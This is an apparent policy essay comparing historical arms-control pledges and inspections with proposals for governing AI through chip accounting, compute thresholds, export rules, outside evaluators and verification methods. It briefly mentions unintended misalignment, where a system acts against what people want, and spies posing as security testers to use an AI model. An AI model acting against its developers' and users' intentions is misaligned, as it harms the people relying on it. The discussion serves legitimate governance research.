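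Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking example. It had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, most often at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of the security service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit both, since the same service had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam also had reason to fear spying, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly read his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misreading contributed to the 2003 invasion. Iran's refusal in 2026 to let inspectors into bombed sites could be ambiguous in the same way.

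Between the world wars, Britain's naval and political leaders opposed inspections of land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how little war material Britain had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem by limiting battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that INF Treaty inspectors should be able to go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The later proposal gave inspectors continuous access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspection would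 embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

### Weapons that armies can do without

A simpler explanation is that states keep promises about weapons they do not much want. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed more than 40 attempts at arms control, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They concluded that military value matters most, and that states weigh it against how horrible a weapon seems. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas but also far more useful, so the states that have them keep them.

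Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least for use against Christians, but European armies adopted it anyway. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms for about 250 years from the early 1600s. They could do this because one government had ended the civil wars and controlled the gunsmiths, even though guns were as effective in Japan as elsewhere. A weapon's military value therefore depends partly on whether anyone else has it.

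CNAS describes cases besides gas in which fear of reprisal led to restraint. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing captured soldiers who carried it. Such restraint can collapse quickly. Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to reply in kind, but the restraint ended after German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated.

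Low military value explains much of why the pledges on Antarctica and nuclear weapons in orbit have held. It is less useful for predicting which pledges will hold, because people often decide that a weapon had little value after noticing that nobody used it. Governments in 1899 could not have known how useful aircraft would become. Scharre and Lamberth find that a legally binding treaty makes little difference by itself, and they point to cases where restraint held without one. One such case is the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. The United States cancelled plans to deploy neutron bombs in Europe after public protests, and no country has openly built large numbers of them.

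### Weapons that people think are wrong

Military value alone doesn't easily explain those protests. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that gas came to be seen as illegitimate because of a particular history, not simply because it was cruel or ineffective. Shells and flamethrowers were cruel too. The 1899 declaration failed to prevent gas warfare, but in Price's account it gave later negotiators something to build on by treating gas as a separate kind of weapon before armies depended on it.

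This helps explain why mutual fear restrained the use of gas throughout the Second World War in Europe but restrained the bombing of cities only briefly. Any use of gas would clearly break the rule, whereas an airman aiming at a factory could easily hit the houses beside it. But Price's argument explains less about Ethiopia and China, where the victims of gas attacks could not retaliate with gas.

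Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945, including in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of direct retaliation is not enough to explain American restraint. Tannenwald finds that officials increasingly treated nuclear use as unacceptable, or expected so much condemnation that they ruled it out. Even Eisenhower and Dulles, who wanted to destroy the taboo in 1953, regarded it as an obstacle.

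These cases have other explanations. Jungle fighters offered few good nuclear targets, and American leaders had to consider how Moscow and Beijing would react. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on a terrorist laboratory. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose considerably when respondents were told it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. A survey does not reproduce a president's decision, but this one suggests that many people's objections to nuclear weapons depend on how well the alternatives would work.

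In the simple model, a norm makes breaking a promise harder or riskier, even when outsiders do not detect the breach themselves, because some people will refuse to take part or will reveal what they know. Norms and inspection may therefore support each other. The norm against germ weapons did not prevent the Soviet programme, but two of the programme's senior scientists eventually exposed it.

### The cases compared

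The ratings of temptation and detectability below are judgements based on the earlier histories. Detectability is how easily outsiders could have noticed a breach at the time. Temptation is easier to misjudge, because a broken promise makes the temptation look strong in hindsight.

Most of the pledges that held combined low or moderate temptation with some outside check. None of the listed pledges clearly held where temptation was high and a breach was hard to detect. Inspections did not stop Iraq, North Korea and Syria from breaking their pledges, but all three governments badly wanted the weapons. Google's principles and Anthropic's promise to pause also failed, even though breaches were easy to detect, because both companies could withdraw with few consequences. The main exception to the pattern is Anthropic's two military limits, which the company has kept at great expense.

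| Pledge | Outcome | Backing | Temptation | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, gas declaration of 1899 | Reinterpreted | Treaty without inspection | High | High |
| Great powers, balloon ban of 1899 | Kept, then allowed to expire | Treaty without inspection | Low, then high | High |
| Italy, Geneva Protocol | Broken and at first denied | Treaty without inspection | High | High |
| European armies, Geneva Protocol, 1939–45 | Kept on the battlefield | Fear of retaliation, norm | Moderate | High |
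| India, CIRUS reactor | Reinterpreted, probably broken in substance | Supplier conditions, almost no inspection | High | High for a test, low for diversion |
| Iraq, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secretly broken | Inspection of declared sites | High | Low before 1991 |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secretly broken, then openly withdrawn | Inspection of declared sites | High | Moderate |
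| Antarctic Treaty | Kept | Inspection by other members | Low | High |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | Kept as far as anyone knows | Treaty without inspection of satellites | Low | Low |
| Japan, atomic energy law | Kept | Domestic law, safeguards, alliance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Japan, space resolution of 1969 | Reinterpreted, then openly withdrawn | Parliamentary resolution | Low, then high | High |
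| Soviet Union, Biological Weapons Convention | Secretly broken | Treaty without inspection | High | Low |
| Scientists, pause before Asilomar | Kept | Reputation among colleagues | Moderate | Moderate |
| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention | Secretly broken | Treaty with inspection | High | High for attacks, low for stocks |
| Meta, ban on military use of Llama | Bypassed, then partly withdrawn | Licence | High | Low |
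| Google, weapons principles of 2018 | Openly withdrawn | Reputation | High | High for the wording, low for use |
| Anthropic, promise to pause | Openly withdrawn | Reputation | High | High |
| Anthropic, two limits on military use | Kept by Anthropic, bypassed through other suppliers | Contract without monitoring | High | High for a change of terms, low for misuse |

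## How far AI resembles nuclear, chemical and biological technology

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear power stations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

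*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works typically justify the comparison by noting that both technologies are dual-use, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and could cause harm on an enormous scale. They also acknowledge that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology because it is software, it changes quickly, and private companies rather than governments lead its development.

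How well the comparison works depends on which part of AI is being compared: the chips developers need to train a model, the weights (the model's parameters) that training produces, or customers' use of the model.

### Chips, weights and uses

The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI chips | AI weights | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
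| Scarce physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | Few | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | None after training | None beyond access to a model |
| Cost of copying | Very high | Moderate | Low for a living sample | Very high | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Holders | Nine states with weapons, more with reactors | Thousands of plants | Many laboratories | Many owners, few very large data centres | One company, or anyone after release | Anyone with access |
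| Civilian value | High | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high | Depends on the use |
| Visibility of misuse | High for tests, lower for hidden plants | High for attacks, low for stocks | Low | Low, though large data centres are visible | Low | Varies widely |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Fast | Very fast | Very fast |
| Who leads | States | Companies | Universities, companies and states | Companies | Companies | Companies, states and individuals |

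Chips are the part of AI most like uranium. Training a leading model takes many advanced chips, and in 2024 a single company, ASML, built all the machines that print the finest circuits, according to *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024). Unlike chips, though, uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. Chips also go into phones, games and financial systems, so a purchase reveals little about the buyer's intentions.

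Weights are more like a germ culture, because one sample is enough to make any number of others. The Llama model that Chinese military researchers adapted has 13 billion parameters, which take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a memory stick. Unlike a germ culture, weights can be kept without special skill. Large models need powerful computers to run, so a thief with a copy might not be able to use it on a large scale. But controls on chips cannot stop people from copying a model that a developer has already released. Hatz notes that even researchers who favour controlling chips recognise that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

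Much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating these parts as one thing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on all eight of its measures, and calls the barriers to entry low. In the RAND study of historical analogues, Vermeer wrote that AI and nuclear technology both require an extremely high level of technology and expertise. Training a leading model is expensive but running a released one is cheap, so both can be right.

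Some of the other ratings in *The Tragedy of Productivity* are harder to defend. The paper treats civilian and military nuclear work as separable, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a research reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. It also says there were decades of warning before nuclear weapons, but physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in 1945.

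Private companies lead the development of AI, and in this respect it differs from nuclear weapons but resembles chemicals. A treaty between governments can restrain those companies only if the governments regulate them, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention regulate their chemical firms.

### Where military work becomes visible

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, applied the concepts of distinguishability and integration to foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. He asked how easily one state could tell another state's military work from its civilian work at each stage of a model's development.

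| Stage | Distinguishability |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for chips |
| Capabilities | Falls as models become more general, learn more about sensitive subjects or become harder to assess |
| Use in a system | Medium for software, high for hardware |
| Deployment | Rises if armed forces use specialised models, falls if civilian advances carry over to military work |

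At the input stage, a satellite might detect a large data centre from its power use and heat. An observer could infer that someone was training a big model there, but not why. Unlike satellite pictures of missile launchers, which suggest a military purpose, a general collection of web pages doesn't suggest any particular use. The data used for fine-tuning, the cheaper training that adapts a finished model to a task, would reveal more.

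Testing a finished model gives only limited evidence of what its owners want it for. A model that can diagnose patients can also help sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that plans deliveries for a shop can plan them for an army. This evidence gets weaker as models improve at more tasks.

The difference between narrow and general models is clearest when a model is attached to a weapon. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is poor at other tasks. He writes that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles. Russia could infer something about American intentions from the system's narrowness. A more general model might also learn to predict the paths of longer-range missiles, although the interceptors would still have limited range.

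In 2024 Hickey thought that civilian advances carried over only weakly to military deployment, because models were not reliable enough for many military tasks. That judgement now looks dated, since the Pentagon has bought general-purpose models from most of the leading American developers. Specialised versions such as Claude Gov could restore some of the difference between civilian and military AI, but only if outsiders can see how they differ from the commercial product.

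Hickey also considers foundation models highly integrated, because people can combine them with many other technologies. Low distinguishability and high integration put AI in the same "dead zone" as cyber weapons and drones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same theory to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

That conclusion still allows narrower agreements. Hickey recommends limiting the weapons that states combine with AI instead of the models. Inspectors can count missiles or drones, though he admits they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its operators could change the software. Limiting weapons would also do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no special hardware.

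### What RAND and Wasil's team concluded

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that rules worked best where the people involved agreed on norms, where there was something physical to control, and where governments cooperated with the private sector. He did not choose one of the four as the best guide, because the answer depends on how AI develops:

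- If AI could cause broad harm, takes substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is a useful model. An agency like the IAEA might then help, if governments agree on the danger.
- If the risks are small, governments could fund research and leave most of the rules to developers, as the United States did with the internet.
- If people can build dangerous AI cheaply, genetic engineering is a better guide, and encryption controls are a warning against heavy-handed restrictions.

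The internet grew out of networks the American government paid for and handed to private operators in 1995. Engineers set its technical standards through open discussion, and their main standards body once refused a government request to make lawful interception easier. This openness encouraged invention, but the early internet posed no obvious danger to human life. Vermeer argues that anyone who wants to govern AI the same way must explain how openness would deal with serious risks and rivalry between countries.

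Restraint in genetic engineering has both succeeded and failed. Scientists observed the pause before the 1975 Asilomar conference. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited in breach of Chinese rules, and he was later sentenced to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. Vermeer thinks much of the difference arose because the Asilomar scientists had to agree only about laboratory safety, whereas embryo editing raised ethical questions that divided people. He doubts that a pause in AI research could work without agreement on the risks, and notes that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause ignored it.

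Vermeer treats genetic engineering separately from biological weapons and therefore classes it as not dual-use. This separation makes Asilomar look more reassuring than it was, because the Soviet biological weapons programme continued despite it.

Vermeer's three scenarios can also apply at the same time. Training the most capable models fits the first, while adapting a released model fits the third. He warns against relying heavily on control of software or model weights.

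Wasil and colleagues studied international agreements instead of whole technologies. They looked at the IAEA, the biological and chemical weapons treaties, the START treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries have coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods since 1996. They drew six lessons:

- An agreement needs strong verification.
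- Its governing body should balance leading powers against the rest of the world. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology.
- Inspectors need access, but members also need to protect secrets.
- The rules must keep up with the technology, which requires expert staff.
- Members are more likely to join if they share in the benefits.
- Enforcement usually depends on other bodies, such as the UN Security Council.

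New START and the Wassenaar Arrangement show how much such agreements depend on relations between their members. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus for every decision, so Russia could obstruct updates to the export control lists and the other members could not expel it. AI rules that needed unanimous approval for each change would probably fall behind the technology quickly.

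Brown and Kaplow's findings on IAEA fuel-cycle assistance suggest that sharing benefits also carries a risk. For AI, sharing access to a hosted model would be safer than sharing its weights, because the supplier could still withdraw access.

### Could a ban depend on purpose?

Chemical weapons law looks like a promising model for AI because it leaves useful industry alone, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it for this reason. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict already covers weapons based on their effects, whatever their physical form. It argues that AI rules should depend on a system's intended use and foreseeable effects rather than the hardware that trained it.

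Inspectors can help enforce the chemical weapons ban by comparing the size of a stockpile with its stated purpose. This check would not work for an AI ban, because a single copy of a model is enough for any purpose.

It is also unclear whose purpose should count. An army that stores chlorine usually decides what to do with it, but an AI developer may run an honest business while a few customers use its model for crime. A ban based only on the developer's intention would permit almost everything, while one based on the customer's intention would work much like existing criminal law. Extending the ban to foreseeable effects would reach careless developers, but some misuse of any general-purpose model is foreseeable, so courts would have to decide how likely and how serious the harm must be, and which precautions are enough.

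A purpose-based ban is more workable for specialised systems. A 1995 protocol on laser weapons, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), prohibits lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" to blind people permanently. The words "or as one of their combat functions" close the "sole object" loophole in the 1899 gas declaration. Similar wording could cover a model fine-tuned to select human targets, but not a general model that is only capable of doing so.

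Governments have banned some uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of the use-based bans it examined were in binding law, and about half included a way to detect violations. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the bans concerned manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. The study found only one ban on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Older laws on hacking and weapons still apply, but lawmakers have mostly written AI bans for harms with identifiable victims, who can complain. Campaigners for international "red lines" focus instead on dangerous capabilities and want developers to show before release that a model lacks them.

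### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in computer programs. A defender asks it to find a flaw, write code that exploits the flaw to prove it is real, and suggest a repair. An attacker can ask for the first two steps in the same words, then use the code to break into someone's network.

| Evidence | Suggests repair | Suggests attack | Why it can mislead |
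|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | | | |
| Training examples | Flaws paired with repairs | Ways to avoid detection | Defenders study attacks too |
| Test results | Good at repairing flaws | Good at exploiting them | They measure ability, not intention |
| Planned customers | Software owners with confirmed identities | Anonymous buyers | Customers can lie |
| **After deployment** | | | |
| Permission | The owner agreed to the test | Nobody asked the owner | A user can invent a client |
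| What happens to the flaw | The user reports it and the owner fixes it | The user hides or sells it | Honest repairs can take months |
| Conduct on the network | The user stays within the agreed test | The user copies data or hides a way back in | Sometimes only the victim can see this |

Before a model is deployed, nearly all the evidence is about what it can do and whom the company hopes to serve. The company may sincerely intend the model to be used for repair, and its choice of customers is some evidence that it does, but it cannot know what each customer will do.

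Evidence of people's purposes improves after deployment, because they begin to act. It is still easy to misread, because attackers can pose as security testers, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did. Hickey points out that a state may also enter a network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack.

Attackers are also hard to pick out when they are rare. Suppose 100,000 people use the model and 100 of them are attackers. If a monitoring system flags 90 per cent of the attackers and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 90 attackers and 999 honest users. Only about one flagged user in twelve would be an attacker, so the company would need further evidence, such as whether the user had permission, before it could fairly accuse anyone.

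If the company released the weights, it would lose even these records. Investigators would have only the evidence on the victim's network, which might not show that anyone had used AI.

A pledge to use such a model "only for defence" would therefore be hard to check. It would be easier to check a promise to test only systems whose owners have agreed and to report every serious flaw to the owner within a fixed time.

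### The case against the comparison

Many critics object that AI is a general capability, not a weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that acquiring a first nuclear weapon changes a state's position at once, whereas AI adds to a state's power gradually. A treaty can forbid the first bomb, but there is no equally obvious point at which to limit AI. Companies also profit from spreading their models widely, whereas no government wanted bombs to spread that way.

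Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two things differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, examples of policies that failed, and evidence that governments once seriously discussed radical plans for international control. This is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because its supporters can treat any resemblance as a model and any difference as a warning. Hatz's review also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely, so it may underrepresent people who think the comparison is a waste of time.

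Critics' objection that AI has many civilian uses and is sold widely for profit weakens the comparison with nuclear bombs more than the comparison with chemicals. Chemicals also have many civilian uses, and companies profit from selling them widely, yet governments agreed to ban them for certain purposes. But AI can be copied, a problem that chemical inspectors never faced.

Thinking of AI as a nuclear weapon could also encourage secrecy or a race. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on international security, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the nuclear arms race. Some have already called for a government AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

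Nuclear history offers little support for relying on secrecy. According to the works Hatz reviewed, the physicist Leo Szilard had limited success in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret, and Soviet spies still obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can harm a government's decisions and damage the trust it needs for cooperation.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison as a practical starting point. It acknowledges that no analogy is perfect, but argues that AI researchers already share some intuitions about nuclear deterrence and that the risks are comparable in scale. The comparison need not encourage a race, because nuclear history also includes agreements such as the 1987 missile treaty. Companies and governments would compete over AI without the analogy, and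 it is hard to tell whether the analogy makes them compete harder. The risk that it does is greatest when people remember the race to build the bomb but forget the later efforts to limit nuclear weapons.

The most serious objection is that an AI system, unlike plutonium, can take a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Wasil and colleagues report that at a British summit in 2023, more than 20 governments, including the United States and China, recognised risks from both deliberate misuse and unintended misalignment, in which a system's behaviour departs from what people want. A company could keep every promise about how people use its model and still cause harm through misalignment.

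Peaceful-use promises do not deal well with accidents, but other parts of nuclear and biological governance address them. The Asilomar rules protected people from well-intentioned experiments. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit, as operators of nuclear power stations must. Others suggest borrowing the nuclear industry's rules for reporting incidents and compensating people after an accident. These rules apply regardless of intent. They would be harder to apply to AI because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, whereas engineers can usually explain how a reactor works.

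*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further, proposing a treaty whose members would promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence by any means, even for peaceful purposes. This ban would avoid arguments about intention, as would the 1946 plan to stop nations from mining uranium. But an inspector could recognise a uranium mine on sight, while developers may not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it.

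## Making limits on AI use checkable

Most proposals for checking AI agreements start with the amount of computation that training requires, which an inspector can count before a model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reports that the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a very large training run needs chips, buildings, electricity and months of work, and these are hard to hide.

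The main proposals borrow from older practices:

| Instrument | Older practice | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs and chip accounting | Nuclear material accounts, advance notice of Antarctic expeditions | Large runs and missing chips that do not match a declaration | Unregistered chips, very efficient training, copied weights |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Resident nuclear inspectors, financial auditors | Skipped tests, weak safeguards, false claims about a model | Dangers nobody thought to test for, use on closed networks |
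| Conditions on chips and cloud access | Peaceful-use clauses in reactor sales | Customers with forbidden owners, very large rentals | Chips from other suppliers, a permitted customer's purpose |
| Benefits in return for inspection | Atoms for Peace, the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Whatever the recipient agrees to open | Countries that can do without the benefit |
| An international agency | The IAEA and the OPCW | Contradictions between members' records | Hidden sites, unless members share intelligence or grant access |

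### Counting chips and training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sketches a declaration system for the United States and China. Each country would have to announce training runs above an agreed amount of computation before they began. Laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. The agreement would give warning of large training runs without limiting what either country could train or build.

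Suppose a developer plans a run of 5×10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 4×10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. That is long enough for inspectors to notice the run and ask about it, and for governments to dispute the answer before the model is finished. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost four years.

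Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because an inspector can count them exactly. Inspectors also don't need to examine every chip. If the operator has secretly moved 5,000 of the 100,000 chips to an undeclared project, inspectors who pick 100 chips at random and check their records against the declared work have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of the diverted chips. If the operator has moved only 200, the chance falls to 18 per cent, but 200 chips could not train a leading model quickly.

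These odds apply only to chips on the register. A country that bought or made chips in secret could train on them without causing any discrepancy in the records, much as Iraq enriched uranium in buildings that inspectors were not entitled to enter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, along with the machines and materials needed to make them. It also proposes changing the chips themselves, for example by limiting the operations they can perform or by making them stop working without a licence. If the licence had to be renewed regularly, suppliers would have the kind of leverage that Canada had over reactor fuel. Some of this hardware is not yet ready for use.

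### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 5×10^26 operations to train will take a ninth as many two years later, or about 5.6×10^25. The same 100,000 chips could then train it in 16 days, or 11,000 chips could train it in 145 days.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the original run, which used five times that many. At this rate of improvement, a developer could reach the same ability without crossing the threshold after about 18 months, less time than governments took to agree on the nuclear agency's statute.

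Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and the European Commission can already revise the one in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using broad tests of ability to decide when to lower a threshold. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the computation, regulators would lower the threshold accordingly. This is sensible, but regulators can respond only after someone has built the more efficient model, and each reduction subjects more ordinary research to inspection.

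Checks on training computation also miss improvements that come from computation spent after training. A finished model can often do better if it works longer on a question or makes many attempts. Suppose it solves a hard problem once in 100 tries, and its user has a program that recognises a correct answer. Then 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of success, with no new training to declare. Inspectors could also watch for heavy chip use after training, but serving millions of ordinary customers requires that too. Daley accepts that training computation is a temporary warning sign and that inspectors will have to change what they monitor.

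### Conditions on chips and rented computing

The United States already uses chip sales to impose conditions on people abroad. In mid-November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule about companies that rent chips instead of buying them. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions.

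A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or one of about 20 other restricted countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take about 53 years to complete the 5×10^26 run.

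The conditions still apply after delivery. If a data centre abroad later rents too much computing power to a restricted company, it needs permission even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre withholds this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Canada had no comparable terms when it agreed to supply India with a reactor.

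The rule works better for identifying owners than uses. A restricted company could rent just under the limit from each of several operators. The rule adds up capacity at data centres that share work, so a single run spread across them should still count, but an operator that sees only its own part may not realise that it does. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. An operator relying on this exemption has to know what the customer is doing, which brings back the difficulty of judging purpose.

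Lawyers doubt that BIS can regulate rented computing. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power did not fall under its export rules, because nothing was shipped to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers. That support suggests BIS thought it needed the bill.

A buyer can also find another supplier. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was developing its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). India could similarly turn to the Soviet Union after 1974. As Chinese chips improve, American conditions will have less influence on buyers.

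Suppliers can reward buyers for sharing information, as well as refuse to sell to them. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if they report every month. A wider bargain could offer poorer countries chips or cheap use of hosted models if they opened their data centres to inspectors. Either offer would appeal mainly to countries that could not build their own industry, so it would do little to persuade the United States or China to accept inspection.

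### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

Inspectors can learn little from chip records about what a finished model can do, so someone has to test the model. An evaluator working inside a company can examine a model before release, try to defeat its safeguards and compare the results with what managers tell the public. Nuclear inspectors who live near a large plant have a similar advantage, because they get to know its routine and notice when it changes.

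In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed his own company to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both promises were voluntary, and their value depends on who chooses the evaluators, which systems they may see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

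Six companies made a broader promise at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that their accord with President Trump covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company appoints an auditor, but they will learn much less if the auditor reports only to the board.

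Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help anyone check the limits that Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract.

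Illinois has also passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers. A legal duty is harder for a company to drop than a pledge on its website, but a company could still write a weak safety plan and pass an audit that only checks whether it followed the plan.

Even a determined evaluator cannot test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so an AI model that passes every test may still be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

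### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring of AI could make an agreement less likely. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections that expose too much, and adds that AI will make this problem worse over time.

Even if a data centre reported only whether it was carrying out a large training run, a year of reports would reveal how often the laboratory ran big experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model was due, or how quickly the country could gather chips in a crisis. It could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better software. The inspected country therefore has to consider what its records might reveal in future, and restricts access to them. This leaves the other country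 less certain about compliance, so it asks for more access.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Inspectors want a 50 per cent chance of noticing an undeclared run, and each report from a data centre adds 10 percentage points, so they need five reports. Each report exposes one unit of secret information and the host will tolerate six, so the two sides can agree. Better software then extracts more from each report. Each now adds 12.5 points, so four are enough, but each also exposes two units of secrets. The host refuses because four reports would expose eight units.

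Domestic politics can make this worse, because no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismology. American opponents of a ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but digging the cavity in secret would have been very difficult. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects critics of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

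His argument is persuasive as a warning, but the outcome depends on whether the chance of detection grows faster than the loss of secrets. If the software in the example had made each report worth 20 points, three reports would have been enough, and they would have exposed six units, just within what the host could accept. The factory sensor in the 1987 missile treaty was one such case, because it revealed little beyond whether a missile was banned.

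Technical researchers have tried to find an AI equivalent of that sensor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. They include security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Someone who defeated one method would still have to get past the others, so no single method would need to reveal everything. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attack.

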